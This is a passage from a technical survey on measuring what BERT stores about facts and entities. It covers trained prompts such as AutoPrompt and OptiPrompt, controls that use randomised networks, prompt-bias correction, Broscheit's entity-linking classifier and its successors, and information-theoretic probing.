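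$$\mathbf{w}^\top \nabla \log p(o \mid \text{prompt})$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the token's input vector and $o$ is the right answer. This only approximates the effect of a swap, so the program tries the highest-scoring tokens in BERT itself and keeps the best one. After many rounds, it returns the prompt that did best on practice facts it had set aside.

AutoPrompt generated the prompt "X playingdrum concertoative electric ____" to ask which instrument someone plays. Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and any word that was an answer in the training facts, so that the program could not write a common answer into the prompt. Their prompts scored about 43%, and they concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests had suggested.

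BERT turns every token into a vector before its first layer, so a prompt doesn't have to consist of tokens at all. OptiPrompt, which Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, introduced, learns the vectors directly. For each relation it places a few free vectors around the subject and the blank, and adjusts them to make the right answers more probable while all of BERT's weights stay fixed. The quantity it minimises is

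$$\text{loss}(r) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P(o_i \mid t_r(s_i))$$

Here $n$ is the number of training facts for relation $r$, $s_i$ and $o_i$ are the subject and answer of fact $i$, and $t_r(s_i)$ is the prompt with that subject filled in. The loss is the average negative log probability that BERT assigns to the right answer. The method adjusts five vectors of 768 numbers each, or 3,840 numbers per relation. The method worked best when the vectors started as those of the words in LAMA's handwritten prompt.

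Zhong and colleagues compared the methods on the version of BERT-base that distinguishes capital letters:

| Prompt | All T-REx facts | Capitals | T-REx facts in LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1% | 68.0% | 21.8% |
| LPAQA (one prompt) | 34.1% | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 59.6% | 38.4% |

OptiPrompt's lead over the handwritten prompts is almost as large on LAMA-UHN as on the full LAMA, so the gain does not come mainly from questions where names hint at the answer. The exceptions are the two relations about capitals, where the handwritten prompts did best. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work for capitals and that the search has trouble finding them. These are also the relations where learning a common answer doesn't help, because nearly every question has a different answer.

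### What the practice facts give away

None of the practice facts appear in LAMA. Knowing that Dante was born in Florence is no help in guessing where John Donne was born, so it seems at first that a prompt could not learn the test answers from them. Zhong and colleagues checked this by predicting LAMA's answers without a language model. A rule that always gives the most common answer among the practice facts for a relation got 17.3% of the test facts right. They then tried a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that also looks at the tokens $w_i$ in the subject's name:

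$$P(o \mid s, r) \propto P(o \mid r) \prod_i P(o \mid w_i)$$

The model multiplies how common the answer is for the relation by how strongly each token in the name is associated with that answer. It scored 24.6% overall. It reached 62.0% on manufacturers by learning, for instance, that products with "Chevrolet" in their names come from Chevrolet.

These results show that the patterns exist, but not that a trained prompt uses them. To test that, Zhong and colleagues replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, which removed everything it had learned in pretraining, and then trained prompts for the resulting network. AutoPrompt got no facts right, but OptiPrompt still got some. On a slightly different selection of facts, OptiPrompt scored 19.9% with the random network and 50.8% with the real BERT.

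The random network got almost all of its right answers by giving one common answer to every question. The learned vectors feed into the hidden state at the blank, and training can shift that state until the network always predicts the same word. On T-REx's continent questions, it answered "Antarctica" every time and scored 72.3%, far more than the real BERT scores with the handwritten prompt.

AutoPrompt's search may be too weak to work on a random network, so its zero there doesn't show that its prompts are free of this effect. On the real BERT, its prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. One of these prompts, "X explorers voting municipal → consecrated ____", made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test, even though Shin and colleagues had barred answer words from the prompts. LPAQA's readable prompts can also skew BERT's answers.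 Adding "a" to "X has the position of ____" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, when the true share was 27.3%.

In a second control, Zhong and colleagues randomised BERT's input vector for each token, along with the output layer, which shares these vectors. The other layers kept their pretrained weights. A word like "football" then has a meaningless vector, but always the same one, so training can still produce a prompt that connects the word with an answer.

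### How a football name leads to FIFA

The relation "member of" shows how a trained readout can learn to predict a fact even if BERT does not encode it. One of the relation's 225 test facts is that the Ghana Football Association is a member of FIFA, football's world governing body. The training facts do not include this one, but they do include other FIFA members with "football" in their names. A readout trained on them can answer the question about Ghana by associating "football" with FIFA, without any information about Ghana's association.

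Naive Bayes got 59.6% on this relation, compared with 2.2% for always giving the most common answer. OptiPrompt got 64.0% (144 of the 225 facts) with the pretrained BERT and 45.8% when BERT's token vectors were random. The 64.0% alone is therefore not enough to conclude that BERT had stored the memberships of 144 organisations.

BERT may also have learned to associate football names with FIFA in pretraining. The handwritten prompt, which involved no practice facts, got 67.1%. A trained prompt could therefore lead BERT to the same answer, "FIFA", because the practice facts supplied it, because BERT already associated football names with FIFA, or because BERT had stored something about Ghana's football association itself.

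### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. A fact counts as easy if at least one of three models trained on the training facts predicts it correctly: Naive Bayes, a BERT that starts with random weights, or a BERT that starts with random token vectors.

| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
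| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt scored nearly 27 points higher than the handwritten prompts on the easy facts but only 2.4 points higher on the hard ones. Most of its improvement therefore came from facts that programs without BERT's knowledge could also predict. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on the hard facts is better evidence that BERT had stored more than the handwritten prompts revealed.

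Much of that gain seems to come from making the question clearer. About 3.4 of the 8.7 points come from three of the 41 relations (religion, nationality and continent), where the handwritten prompts got between 0% and 3% of the hard facts right. Given "Snowdon is located in ____", BERT answered "Wales", which is true but isn't a continent. The religion and nationality prompts both invite an adjective when the expected answer is often a noun. A trained prompt can indicate what kind of word is expected without supplying the fact.

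Training a prompt can also lower its accuracy on some facts. Of the "member of" facts, 139 are easy and 86 are hard. OptiPrompt got 95.0% of the easy ones and 14.0% of the hard ones right, while the handwritten prompt got 87.1% and 34.9%. The trained prompt had learned to predict football associations and did worse when the answer was something else.

Zhong and colleagues caution that some hard facts may follow from patterns their three programs missed. Some easy facts may be ones that BERT knows anyway, and others need little knowledge, such as the capital of Sarajevo Canton being Sarajevo. Most importantly, the controls do not show which strategy produced a given answer. Subtracting the random network's 19.9% from 50.8% also doesn't measure BERT's knowledge, because a trained prompt may exploit the practice facts better with a real language model.

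### Removing a prompt's built-in preference

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, hid the subject in each prompt to measure the prompt's bias toward particular answers. BERT-base then gave "Christian" a probability of about 90% in the handwritten prompt for religion. All the prompts they tested were biased, and those from AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt were the most biased. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) also found that trained prompts are more biased than handwritten ones.

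Xu and colleagues then removed the preference by subtracting one hidden state from another at the blank:

$$\tilde{V}_{T(x)} = V_{T(x)} - V_{T(\cdot)}$$

$V_{T(x)}$ is BERT's final hidden state at the blank when prompt $T$ contains subject $x$, and $V_{T(\cdot)}$ is the state when a mask symbol replaces the subject. The output layer predicts the missing word from the difference between the two states. BERT also chooses only among words of the right type, which solves the "Wales" problem and raises the scores of all the prompts.

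Before the subtraction, BERT-base scored 37.1% on LAMA with handwritten prompts, 43.9% with AutoPrompt and 49.7% with OptiPrompt. Afterwards it scored 32.4%, 33.4% and 34.1%, so OptiPrompt's lead over handwritten prompts shrank from 12.6 points to 1.7. OptiPrompt kept more of its lead on BERT-large, where it scored 38.6% after the subtraction and handwritten prompts scored 32.2%.

A prompt's bias toward certain answers can also hide knowledge. BERT-base first gave the position of the ice hockey player Vladislav Tretiak as "midfielder", but after the subtraction it correctly gave "goaltender". On WIKI-UNI, a similar test in which all answers are about equally common, the subtraction raised the score for handwritten prompts from 20.0% to 24.2%, while OptiPrompt reached 25.7%. For BERT-base, then, most of the LAMA gain from training prompts comes from better guesses about which answers are common.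 Handwritten prompts underestimate its knowledge, but by much less than the LAMA increase from 31.1% to 48.6% suggests.

### Telling recall from heuristics

Zhong and colleagues left open how a model arrived at a particular answer, a question that more recent work on autoregressive models takes up. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly answers that the author Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden. The model may have stored that fact or relied on her name looking Swedish. The paper's method, PRISM, collects separate examples of each kind of answer for a given model.

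Saynova and colleagues count an answer as exact recall only if it is correct, of the right type, and among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the question. The subject must also be popular enough on Wikipedia that the model has probably memorised the fact, and filters like those behind LAMA-UHN must find no clue in the name or the prompt. To collect examples of heuristics, they asked about invented people. The model can't recall facts about them, so a confident answer must come from the name or the wording. Answers that change with the paraphrase count as guesses.

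They built these collections for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, and re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had treated as recalled because GPT-2 XL completed them correctly. They judged that GPT-2 XL probably relied on heuristics for 510 of these, and that 365 were too obscure for it to have memorised.

Saynova and colleagues then used causal tracing, which scrambles the subject's name in the prompt and restores the model's original internal values one position and layer at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. For exact recall, the middle layers at the last token of the name mattered most. For guesses, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most, and for invented people, no single position stood out. When they mixed the three kinds in equal parts, the average looked like exact recall, although two-thirds of the examples were something else. A small classifier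 given these traces could also distinguish the three kinds and a fourth, ordinary text with no fact to complete, with 72 to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for chance.

This suggests that a model's internal activity can help show how it reached an answer, but Saynova and colleagues did not test BERT or other masked models. They also acknowledge that their filters let some doubtful examples through and can show only that a shortcut was available, not that the model used it.

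Names may matter less when a question does not state them directly. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that identify the entity through context and found no systematic evidence that real names biased the answers. But the models generally did worse on these questions, and the analysis covered only a limited set of common names.

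Oji and colleagues used a more direct method, changing the text a model is trained on. Their model, trained on English and then on Persian, got 46.6% of the Persian questions right when the wrong options were close to the truth. When they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of the test, the score fell to 32.4%. When they instead deleted a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence about those subjects, the score was 47.2%. The drop must therefore come from losing the text about those subjects, not from having less training text. A model trained on no Persian scored 26.0%, so much of the remaining 32.4% was close to guessing. Running the same test on BERT would require pretraining it again without the passages about the entities in question.

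## Training an entity classifier on frozen and fine-tuned BERT

Even with a trained prompt, BERT's answer comes from its output layer, which can only predict word pieces. An entity classifier predicts entities instead, so it can distinguish Thor the film from Thor the god. Broscheit trained one to find out whether a single layer on top of BERT could handle all of entity linking, and how much BERT encodes about entities before it is trained on that task. The classifier linked entities well, but its scores are much harder to interpret as a measure of what BERT had already encoded.

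### One score for every entity

BERT's last layer produces a hidden state $c_i$ for each token $i$. The classifier is a matrix $E$ with one row of 768 weights for each of about 700,000 Wikipedia entities. To get the probability that token $v_i$, in surrounding text $h$, refers to entity $j$, it multiplies the two lists of numbers item by item, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

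$$p(j \mid v_i, h) = \sigma(E_j \cdot c_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

As an invented example, suppose that hidden states have three numbers instead of 768, and that these track how much the context concerns cinema, comics and ancient religion. The individual numbers in real hidden states rarely have such clear meanings. In "The first Thor was all about introducing Asgard", the state at "Thor" might be (2, 1, −1). In "Farmers prayed to Thor for rain", it might be (−1, 0, 2).

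| Entity | Row of $E$ | Total, film sentence | Probability | Total, farmers sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor (film) | (1.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 4.0 | 0.98 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| Thor (comics) | (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Thor (god) | (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5) | −2.0 | 0.12 | 3.5 | 0.97 |

The rows of $E$ are the same in both sentences and only the hidden state changes, so whatever distinguishes one use of "Thor" from the other must come from BERT. The probabilities in a column don't add up to one, because the classifier scores each entity separately, unlike the softmax in BERT's output layer.

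For every token, the classifier predicts either an entity or "Nil", which means that the token refers to no entity. The tokens that get an entity are the mentions, so finding them needs no separate step.

### Labels from Wikipedia's links

Training requires text already labelled with the entity each name refers to. Broscheit took these labels from the links inside Wikipedia. In the sentence about Asgard, for example, the word "Thor" links to the page for the film, so the film is its label.

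Wikipedia's editors usually link only the first appearance of a name in an article. A classifier trained on the links alone would learn from the many unlinked appearances of "Thor" that the name often refers to nothing. Broscheit therefore kept only passages with a minimum number of links, and used string matching to find every other occurrence of any text that serves as a link somewhere in Wikipedia. The label for each such occurrence gives every possible entity a probability equal to the share of the name's links that point to it. An unlinked "Thor" might get 0.5 for the film, 0.3 for the comic-book character and 0.2 for the god.

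These shares also include Nil, and without a correction "United States" would have a large chance of referring to nothing. Broscheit computed the average share of unlinked mentions, $\bar{p}$, for the 1,000 most frequent entities, on the assumption that their names should always link to something. For each name, the procedure then subtracts

$$\frac{\bar{p}}{1-\bar{p}} \times (\text{number of linked occurrences})$$

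from the number of unlinked ones. If $\bar{p}$ were 0.6, each linked occurrence would cancel 1.5 unlinked ones. A name with 40 linked and 60 unlinked occurrences would end up with no Nil share at all. An ordinary word with 10 linked and 90 unlinked occurrences would keep 75 of the 90, and Nil would remain by far its likeliest label.

The mixed labels don't depend on the surrounding sentence. Broscheit intended them to teach the model which entity a name usually refers to. But a classifier can learn that from any network that gives different names different vectors, even if the network encodes nothing else about the entities.

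### Learning from the most tempting mistakes

Updating all 700,000 rows for every token would need more memory than Broscheit's GPUs had, so each training step used at most 10,240 entities. These included all the correct entities for the current batch of passages. The rest were hard negatives, the wrong entities that the current model scored highest on that batch.

For a passage $C$ and the chosen set of entities $N_b$, the loss is

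$$L = \frac{1}{|N_b|\,|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in N_b} -\big[\,y_{ij}\log\sigma(E_j \cdot c_i) + (1-y_{ij})\log(1-\sigma(E_j \cdot c_i))\big]$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the label, 1 for the right entity and 0 for a wrong one, or a share in between for a mixed label. In the film sentence above, the film contributes 0.02 to the sum and the god 0.13. The comic-book character contributes 2.13, because the model gave a wrong entity a probability of 0.88. Most of the correction therefore goes to the confusion between the film and the character. A random wrong entity, such as a Portuguese village, would probably already have a probability near zero and would teach the model almost nothing.

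Broscheit trained the model twice. The first run covered 700,000 entities and used 8.8 million passages of 110 tokens for four epochs of five days each. The second run cut the list to about 500,000 entities, lengthened the passages to 250 tokens and kept at most 500 passages per entity, so that famous entities took up less of the data. That left 2.4 million passages, which Broscheit used for 14 epochs of three days each. Both runs began with BERT frozen, so that only the classifier learned. BERT's weights began training too after 1.5 epochs in the first run and after three in the second.

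### Results on news stories

Broscheit tested the models on AIDA, a collection of Reuters news stories whose names people linked to Wikipedia by hand. It has 18,448 linked mentions in 946 training stories and 4,485 in 231 test stories (Kolitsas, Ganea and Hofmann, 2018, *End-to-End Neural Entity Linking*). The main score is strong F1, which is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision, $P$, is the share of the model's links that are right, and recall, $R$, is the share of the human links that the model found. "Strong" means that every token of a mention must have the right entity. The table also shows how often the model's top-ranked entity was right for the mentions that people had marked, ignoring Nil.

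| Model | Strong F1 | Right entity for marked mentions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and classifier trained on AIDA only | 49.6 | 52.8 |
| Classifier trained on Wikipedia over frozen BERT, 700,000 entities | 64.7 | 68.6 |
| Same, 500,000 entities | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| BERT also trained on Wikipedia, 700,000 entities | 74.8 | 78.8 |
| Same, 500,000 entities | 79.3 | 87.9 |
| Kolitsas and colleagues, mentions found by a separate program | 74.6 | not reported |
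| Kolitsas and colleagues, mentions and entities chosen jointly | 82.4 | 87.3 |

The strongest competitor, the joint system of Kolitsas and colleagues, came out shortly before BERT and uses older components. It considers every stretch of text that could be a name, looks up its possible entities in a table compiled largely from Wikipedia's links, and scores each pair by combining a similarity between vectors with how often the name refers to that entity. If no pair scores high enough, the system does not treat the text as a mention. Finding and linking mentions together helps with cases like "The New York Times", where a separate program might mark only "New York" and the linking step could not correct the error.

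Broscheit's best model, which used no table of names, beat the version with separate steps and came within about three points of the joint system. It chose the right entity for marked mentions slightly more often than the joint system (87.9% against 87.3%), so its remaining disadvantage probably came from deciding which words to link.

Broscheit examined 100 random errors that the 700,000-entity model made on AIDA's validation set. In 57 of them, the model had predicted Nil where there was an entity. In 12, the human annotation was wrong, and in only three had the model misplaced a boundary. Most of the rest were wrong entities, some of them close in meaning or name to the right one. Broscheit suspected that the missed entities appeared rarely in the training data, and therefore limited the passages per entity in the later run. That run did much better, but the passage length, the length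 of training and the size of the entity list also changed, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

### What the gaps between the scores can show

Broscheit argues that the gap of 15 to 18 points of strong F1 between the AIDA-only model and the model with the frozen stage shows how much entity knowledge plain BERT already had. The further 10 to 12 points from training BERT on Wikipedia would then reflect knowledge that BERT gained.

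The problem with the first claim is that the AIDA-only model lacked both a frozen stage and training on Wikipedia's entity labels. Its classifier started from scratch and learned from fewer than 19,000 mentions, and as Broscheit notes, it cannot link an entity that is absent from AIDA's training stories. The other model's classifier had learned from millions of labelled Wikipedia passages. Even if BERT's vectors identified only the name, this classifier would have had a large advantage, because it would have learned which entity each name usually refers to.

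In results collected by Haffoudhi and colleagues, a baseline that ignores context and always picks the entity a name most often refers to gets 63.5% of AIDA's marked test mentions right. The models with the frozen stage got 68.6% and 67.8%. The comparison is rough because the baseline comes from a later version of the benchmark with its own list of entities and names, but it suggests that little of the models' accuracy depends on knowledge of the entities or sensitivity to context.

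In the "frozen" setup, BERT was frozen only during the Wikipedia stage. Before the test, Broscheit trained every model for up to 30 passes over AIDA's training stories, freezing the classifier, BERT's token vectors and its first two layers, and updating the other ten layers. The scores of 64.7 and 67.8 therefore come from a BERT already trained to link names in Reuters stories. Broscheit does not report AIDA results with BERT frozen throughout, which would be the natural measure of what BERT contributes without fine-tuning.

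The gap between the AIDA-only model and the frozen-stage model shows that a classifier trained on Wikipedia over plain BERT learns something that carries over to news stories. But the gap can't show how much of this comes from BERT's pretraining, Wikipedia's labels or the AIDA training. It may also understate what BERT encodes, since the frozen stage was short and the classifier might have improved with more training. A run on a BERT with random weights would have helped separate these possibilities, but Broscheit didn't include one.

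The gap between the frozen stage and full training is easier to interpret, because both models had Wikipedia's labels and the same AIDA training. The fully trained model also trained for much longer, 14 passes against three in the later run. But in Broscheit's plot of that run, accuracy jumps at the fourth pass, when BERT's weights began to train, which is good evidence that changing BERT itself helped. Full training raised accuracy on marked mentions by 20 points in that run, so BERT's hidden states became much better at separating one entity from another.

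BERT's pretraining data already included Wikipedia's text, so the new information was mainly in the links. This suggests that learning to fill in missing words left many entities hard to tell apart, at least for a linear classifier. It is weaker evidence about relational knowledge, which a model can lack even if it separates entities well.

### Can a model without BERT's pretraining do as well?

Training the same kind of linker from random weights would measure the value of pretraining more directly. Févry, FitzGerald and colleagues (2020) came close to this in *Empirical Evaluation of Pretraining Strategies for Supervised Entity Linking*. They trained a four-layer Transformer, a third as deep as BERT-base, from random weights on 17 million entity mentions from Wikipedia. The model stores a vector for each of 5.7 million entities, builds a vector for each mention from the hidden states of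 its first and last tokens, and multiplies the two to get a score.

On AIDA's validation stories, with the mentions marked, this network picked the right entity from all 5.7 million 91.7% of the time. Broscheit's best BERT model got 92.3% on a very similar measure, choosing from about 500,000. A small network without BERT's pretraining thus nearly matched a fine-tuned BERT, despite having many more entities to choose from. High accuracy at naming entities is therefore weak evidence that BERT's pretraining supplied the knowledge, since a model without BERT can learn most of it from Wikipedia's labels.

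The gap was wider when the models also had to find the mentions. The small network scored 76.7 on the AIDA test stories, against 79.3 for Broscheit's. Févry and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT's size and to its pretraining on far more unlabelled text. This is plausible, but the two systems also differ in how they find mentions, and neither paper includes an experiment that changes only the starting weights.

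Févry and colleagues tested whether predicting missing words and entities at the same time helps. They tried several designs, including a 12-layer network with the entity task attached at the fourth layer, and none improved the results. Hiding or replacing some of the tokens during entity-linking training, as in BERT's pretraining, did help. It raised accuracy on the validation stories from 88.1% to 92.2% before any training on AIDA. A likely reason is that learning to recognize "Yuri Gagarin" with one of the two names hidden helps the network handle partial names. After training on AIDA, the benefit shrank to less than a percentage point.

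Their experiments also show how much an entity-linking score depends on the candidate list. Their headline accuracy on AIDA's test set, 96.7%, uses a ready-made table that gives about 14 candidates per mention and almost always includes the right one. With a different table, which gives about 67 candidates, accuracy is 92.5%. A version trained only on AIDA, not Wikipedia, reached 88.4% on the validation stories with a shortlist, while Broscheit's AIDA-only BERT got 67.6% on the same stories without one. Broscheit's low score therefore reflects the difficulty of choosing among hundreds of thousands of entities after little training more than a weakness in BERT.

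### SpEL: the same design, four years later

SpEL (Shavarani and Sarkar, 2023) builds on Broscheit's design, in which one matrix on top of a pretrained model scores every entity for every token. It scored 85.5 on the AIDA test stories with a model about the size of BERT-base and 85.8 with a larger one, both more than six points above Broscheit's 79.3. Four changes could account for the improvement.

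SpEL's most basic change is replacing BERT with RoBERTa. It also adds a training stage. Broscheit's tokenization put special space symbols around linked names, which helps a model learn where mentions begin and end. Unannotated news stories lack these symbols, so SpEL trains on Wikipedia a second time without them before it trains on AIDA.

SpEL also assigns all the tokens of a word to the same entity. If a model splits the name of the singer Mika into two tokens, it may link them to different people. SpEL averages each entity's probability over the tokens of a word, then joins neighbouring words with the same predicted entity. It discards any mention that consists only of a punctuation mark or a word like "by".

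The last change makes the test easier. For the AIDA results, Shavarani and Sarkar cut the output list from 500,000 entities to the roughly 5,600 that occur in AIDA. Broscheit's list included AIDA's entities among about half a million others. With the full 500,000-entity list, SpEL scores 82.3 with the smaller model and 82.2 with the larger. That is about three points better than Broscheit, so roughly half of the headline gain came from shortening the list. Shavarani and Sarkar made the other changes together, and the results do not show how much each contributed.

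Shavarani and Sarkar were also concerned that two decades of work on the same news stories had tuned systems to those stories. They linked the names in 131 Reuters stories from December 2020 by hand and tested SpEL on them with the full list. The larger model scored 77.5. Adding popular shortlists of candidates for each name had helped slightly on the old test stories, but here it cut the score to 59.4 because the shortlists lack many of the names and entities in the 2020 news.

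The retest in *Unified Examination of Entity Linking in Absence of Candidate Sets*, which Shavarani and Sarkar co-wrote, shows that other systems depend on candidate lists much more than SpEL does. The system of Kolitsas and colleagues, which had beaten Broscheit's, scored close to zero when it had to choose from all of AIDA's entities. The entity linker that Poerner and colleagues built by adding entity vectors to BERT fell from 84.8 to 18.8. SpEL scored about two points below its best result with lists on the validation stories, and it had the highest score in the comparison on the 2020 stories. The comparison leaves out Broscheit's and Févry's systems because their training code was unavailable or the training did not converge.

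### Fixed lists, descriptions and names

The main limit of Broscheit's design is that each entity needs its own row of weights, trained on examples of that entity. A company founded last month has no row. Shavarani and Sarkar acknowledge the same limit for SpEL, which cannot detect entities outside its list.

A small change to the classifier's formula removes this limit. Instead of storing a row for each entity, a system can compute one from a text about the entity. BLINK, a widely used linker, does this with two copies of BERT. *Bridging Lexical Divergence* (2026), which applies the method to scientific terms and still starts from BLINK's weights, sets it out in detail. One copy, $T_m$, reads the mention with its context, and the other, $T_e$, reads the entity's title and description. The score is again a product of two vectors:

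$$s(m,e) = y_m \cdot y_e, \qquad y_m = T_m(\text{context and mention}), \quad y_e = T_e(\text{title and description})$$

Adding a new entity only requires writing a description of it and running that description through the second copy. Another approach is to generate the entity's name. GENRE, a 2020 system, generates the title of a Wikipedia page one token at a time, constrained to existing titles.

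*Evaluating Design Decisions for Dual Encoder-based Entity Disambiguation* (Rücker and Akbik, 2025) compares the three approaches on ZELDA, a benchmark with common training data from Wikipedia and nine test sets, including AIDA, in which the mentions are already marked. These results are without a shortlist, so every system chooses from about 822,000 entities. The "overshadowed" column covers cases where a more famous entity has the same name.

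| Approach | Average of nine sets | AIDA | Rare entities | Overshadowed entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-list classifier (after Févry and colleagues) | 70.7 | 79.2 | 63.8 | 43.4 |
| Name generation (GENRE) | 72.2 | 72.4 | 95.3 | 38.7 |
| Description matching (VERBALIZED) | 81.0 | 82.6 | 98.6 | 65.3 |

The fixed-list classifier does respectably on AIDA and badly on rare entities, as one would expect from ZELDA's training data. That data has 2.6 million mentions for about 822,000 entities, or roughly three examples on average for each entity's row of weights. Name generation handles rare entities well, probably because their names are often distinctive and a system can copy them. It does worst when an entity shares its name with a more famous one.

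Classifiers over a fixed entity list can do better than these results suggest. SpEL's larger model, trained on three million Wikipedia passages rather than ZELDA's 95,000 paragraphs, beat GENRE by about two points on the 2020 news stories. A classifier works well with a short list of well-known entities and many examples of each, but it struggles when the list is long and the examples are few, as they are for most entries in a large knowledge base.

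Rücker and Akbik also found that description matching worked much better with hard negatives, which Broscheit had used too. When the training contrasted each right entity with the wrong ones most easily confused with it, the average score was 64.5, against 54.4 when the wrong answers were just the other entities in the same batch. (These tests used only AIDA for training, so the scores are lower than those in the table.) Fuller descriptions helped less. With only the entity's title, the score was 63.7, and adding a short description and categories such as "physicist" raised it to 65.0.

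Description matching works better than a fixed-list classifier for building an entity linker, but worse for measuring what BERT has stored about entities. A system given the description "football stadium in London, England" can link Wembley to a story about a cup final without having stored anything about Wembley. The fixed-list classifier receives no descriptions, so the information it uses to recognize an entity must come from BERT's weights, its own weights or the passage.

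### Entity linking in 2025 and 2026

The best systems now retrieve a handful of candidates and have a large language model pick one, instead of using one score for everything. In 2023, Shavarani and Sarkar asked GPT-4 to mark up the AIDA stories with Wikipedia titles. It scored 66.2 at best on the test stories, compared with 85.8 for SpEL. One common failure was an incomplete title, such as "Leicestershire" for Leicestershire County Cricket Club. Choosing from a list avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to reproduce the exact title.

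In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini 16 candidates, with descriptions, for each marked mention. The average score on ZELDA was 86.3 when the candidates came from BM25, a keyword search that needs no training, and 88.5 when they came from VERBALIZED, the description matcher in the table above. VERBALIZED's best score without the language model is 82.3. On overshadowed entities, the score went from 66.3 to 83.8.

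Even so, names are still a problem. In several cases that Polat and colleagues examined, the language model chose England the country even though the sentence clearly described a football match and the England team was among the candidates. Unlike a system such as VERBALIZED, the language model can answer that none of the candidates fits. When keyword search produced the candidate lists, the right entity was missing from 9.6% of them, and GPT-5.4-mini recognized a little under half of these cases.

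Another option is to avoid training altogether. LELA, the system of Haffoudhi and colleagues, averaged up to 77.5 on ZELDA with reasoning models not trained on entity linking. A fixed-list classifier trained on ZELDA's own data got 72.7 with the same shortlists. LELA is slower, however. On a benchmark of acronyms, it took 14 to 57 seconds per mention, depending on the language model, whereas BLINK took 0.9 seconds but got only 6.4% right. Haffoudhi and colleagues still recommend a fine-tuned model for anyone who has labelled examples and a lot of text to process. In one of their tests, on a *Star Trek* fan wiki, a fine-tuned model needed over 400 labelled mentions to match LELA's best version.

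When speed matters, the dot product is still the standard way to score entities. *The Million-Label NER* (2026) describes a system that computes and stores a vector for each entity in advance, so it can quickly find the nearest ones to a mention even among millions. The stored vectors are like the rows of Broscheit's matrix, except that a text encoder produces them.

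## What a trained readout can show about stored knowledge

When Broscheit's classifier, trained on top of a frozen BERT, links "Thor" to the right film, its score doesn't show how much of the knowledge came from BERT and how much the classifier learned in training. Every probe has this problem, and researchers have proposed several ways to handle it since 2019. Most of their experiments concern grammar, such as predicting whether a word is a noun or a verb, so some of the ideas need adapting for entities.

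### The text already contains the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, started from the obvious question of how much information a hidden state contains about a label. Information theory has a standard measure for this, mutual information:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$T$ is the label, such as an entity, and $R$ is the representation, such as a hidden state. The entropy $H(T)$ measures how uncertain the label is, and the conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ measures how uncertain it remains once the representation is known.

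By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a representation can add information about a label. BERT's weights are fixed and its only input is the text, so its hidden states can't contain more information about which Thor a sentence means than the sentence does. They contain exactly as much, about this or any other label, as long as no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors. An exact match is extremely unlikely with hundreds of real numbers per token, so one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors.

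This argument doesn't depend on what BERT learned. A BERT with random weights would also produce a different vector for every sentence, and by this measure it would contain just as much information about Thor. Mutual information doesn't measure relational knowledge either. Dante was born in only one city, so once it is clear who "Dante" is, the name determines the birthplace. The mutual information between the two is as high as it can be, even for a reader who has never heard of Dante.

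The theory also contradicts the usual advice to keep probes small. A probe's average loss can only overstate the uncertainty that remains, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate of the mutual information, whatever its size. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between a probe that finds structure in the hidden states and one that learns the task itself. The enormous size of Broscheit's classifier would then not be a problem, but only because the classifier would be estimating a quantity that reveals nothing about BERT.

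Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT's hidden states with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. In theory, a perfect probe could never do worse with BERT, because its hidden states identify the word and add the context. In practice, BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and on grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but never by more than 12%. The probes had limited training data, and some information was too hard for them to learn to extract. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend studying how easy the information is to extract. Under this approach, saying that BERT encodes which entity a mention refers to has to mean that BERT makes the entity easy to extract.

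### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give ease of extraction a precise definition. Their motivating example is a set of intercepted messages in code. The messages contain full information about the enemy's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone else. The definition therefore starts with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of the prediction methods that a reader is able to use, for example all linear classifiers:

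$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first quantity is the lowest average penalty that any method in the set can achieve when predicting $Y$ from $X$. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the method assigns to the right answer, as in BERT's training. $\varnothing$ means that the method is not given $X$. Usable information is therefore how much access to $X$ reduces the lowest achievable average penalty.

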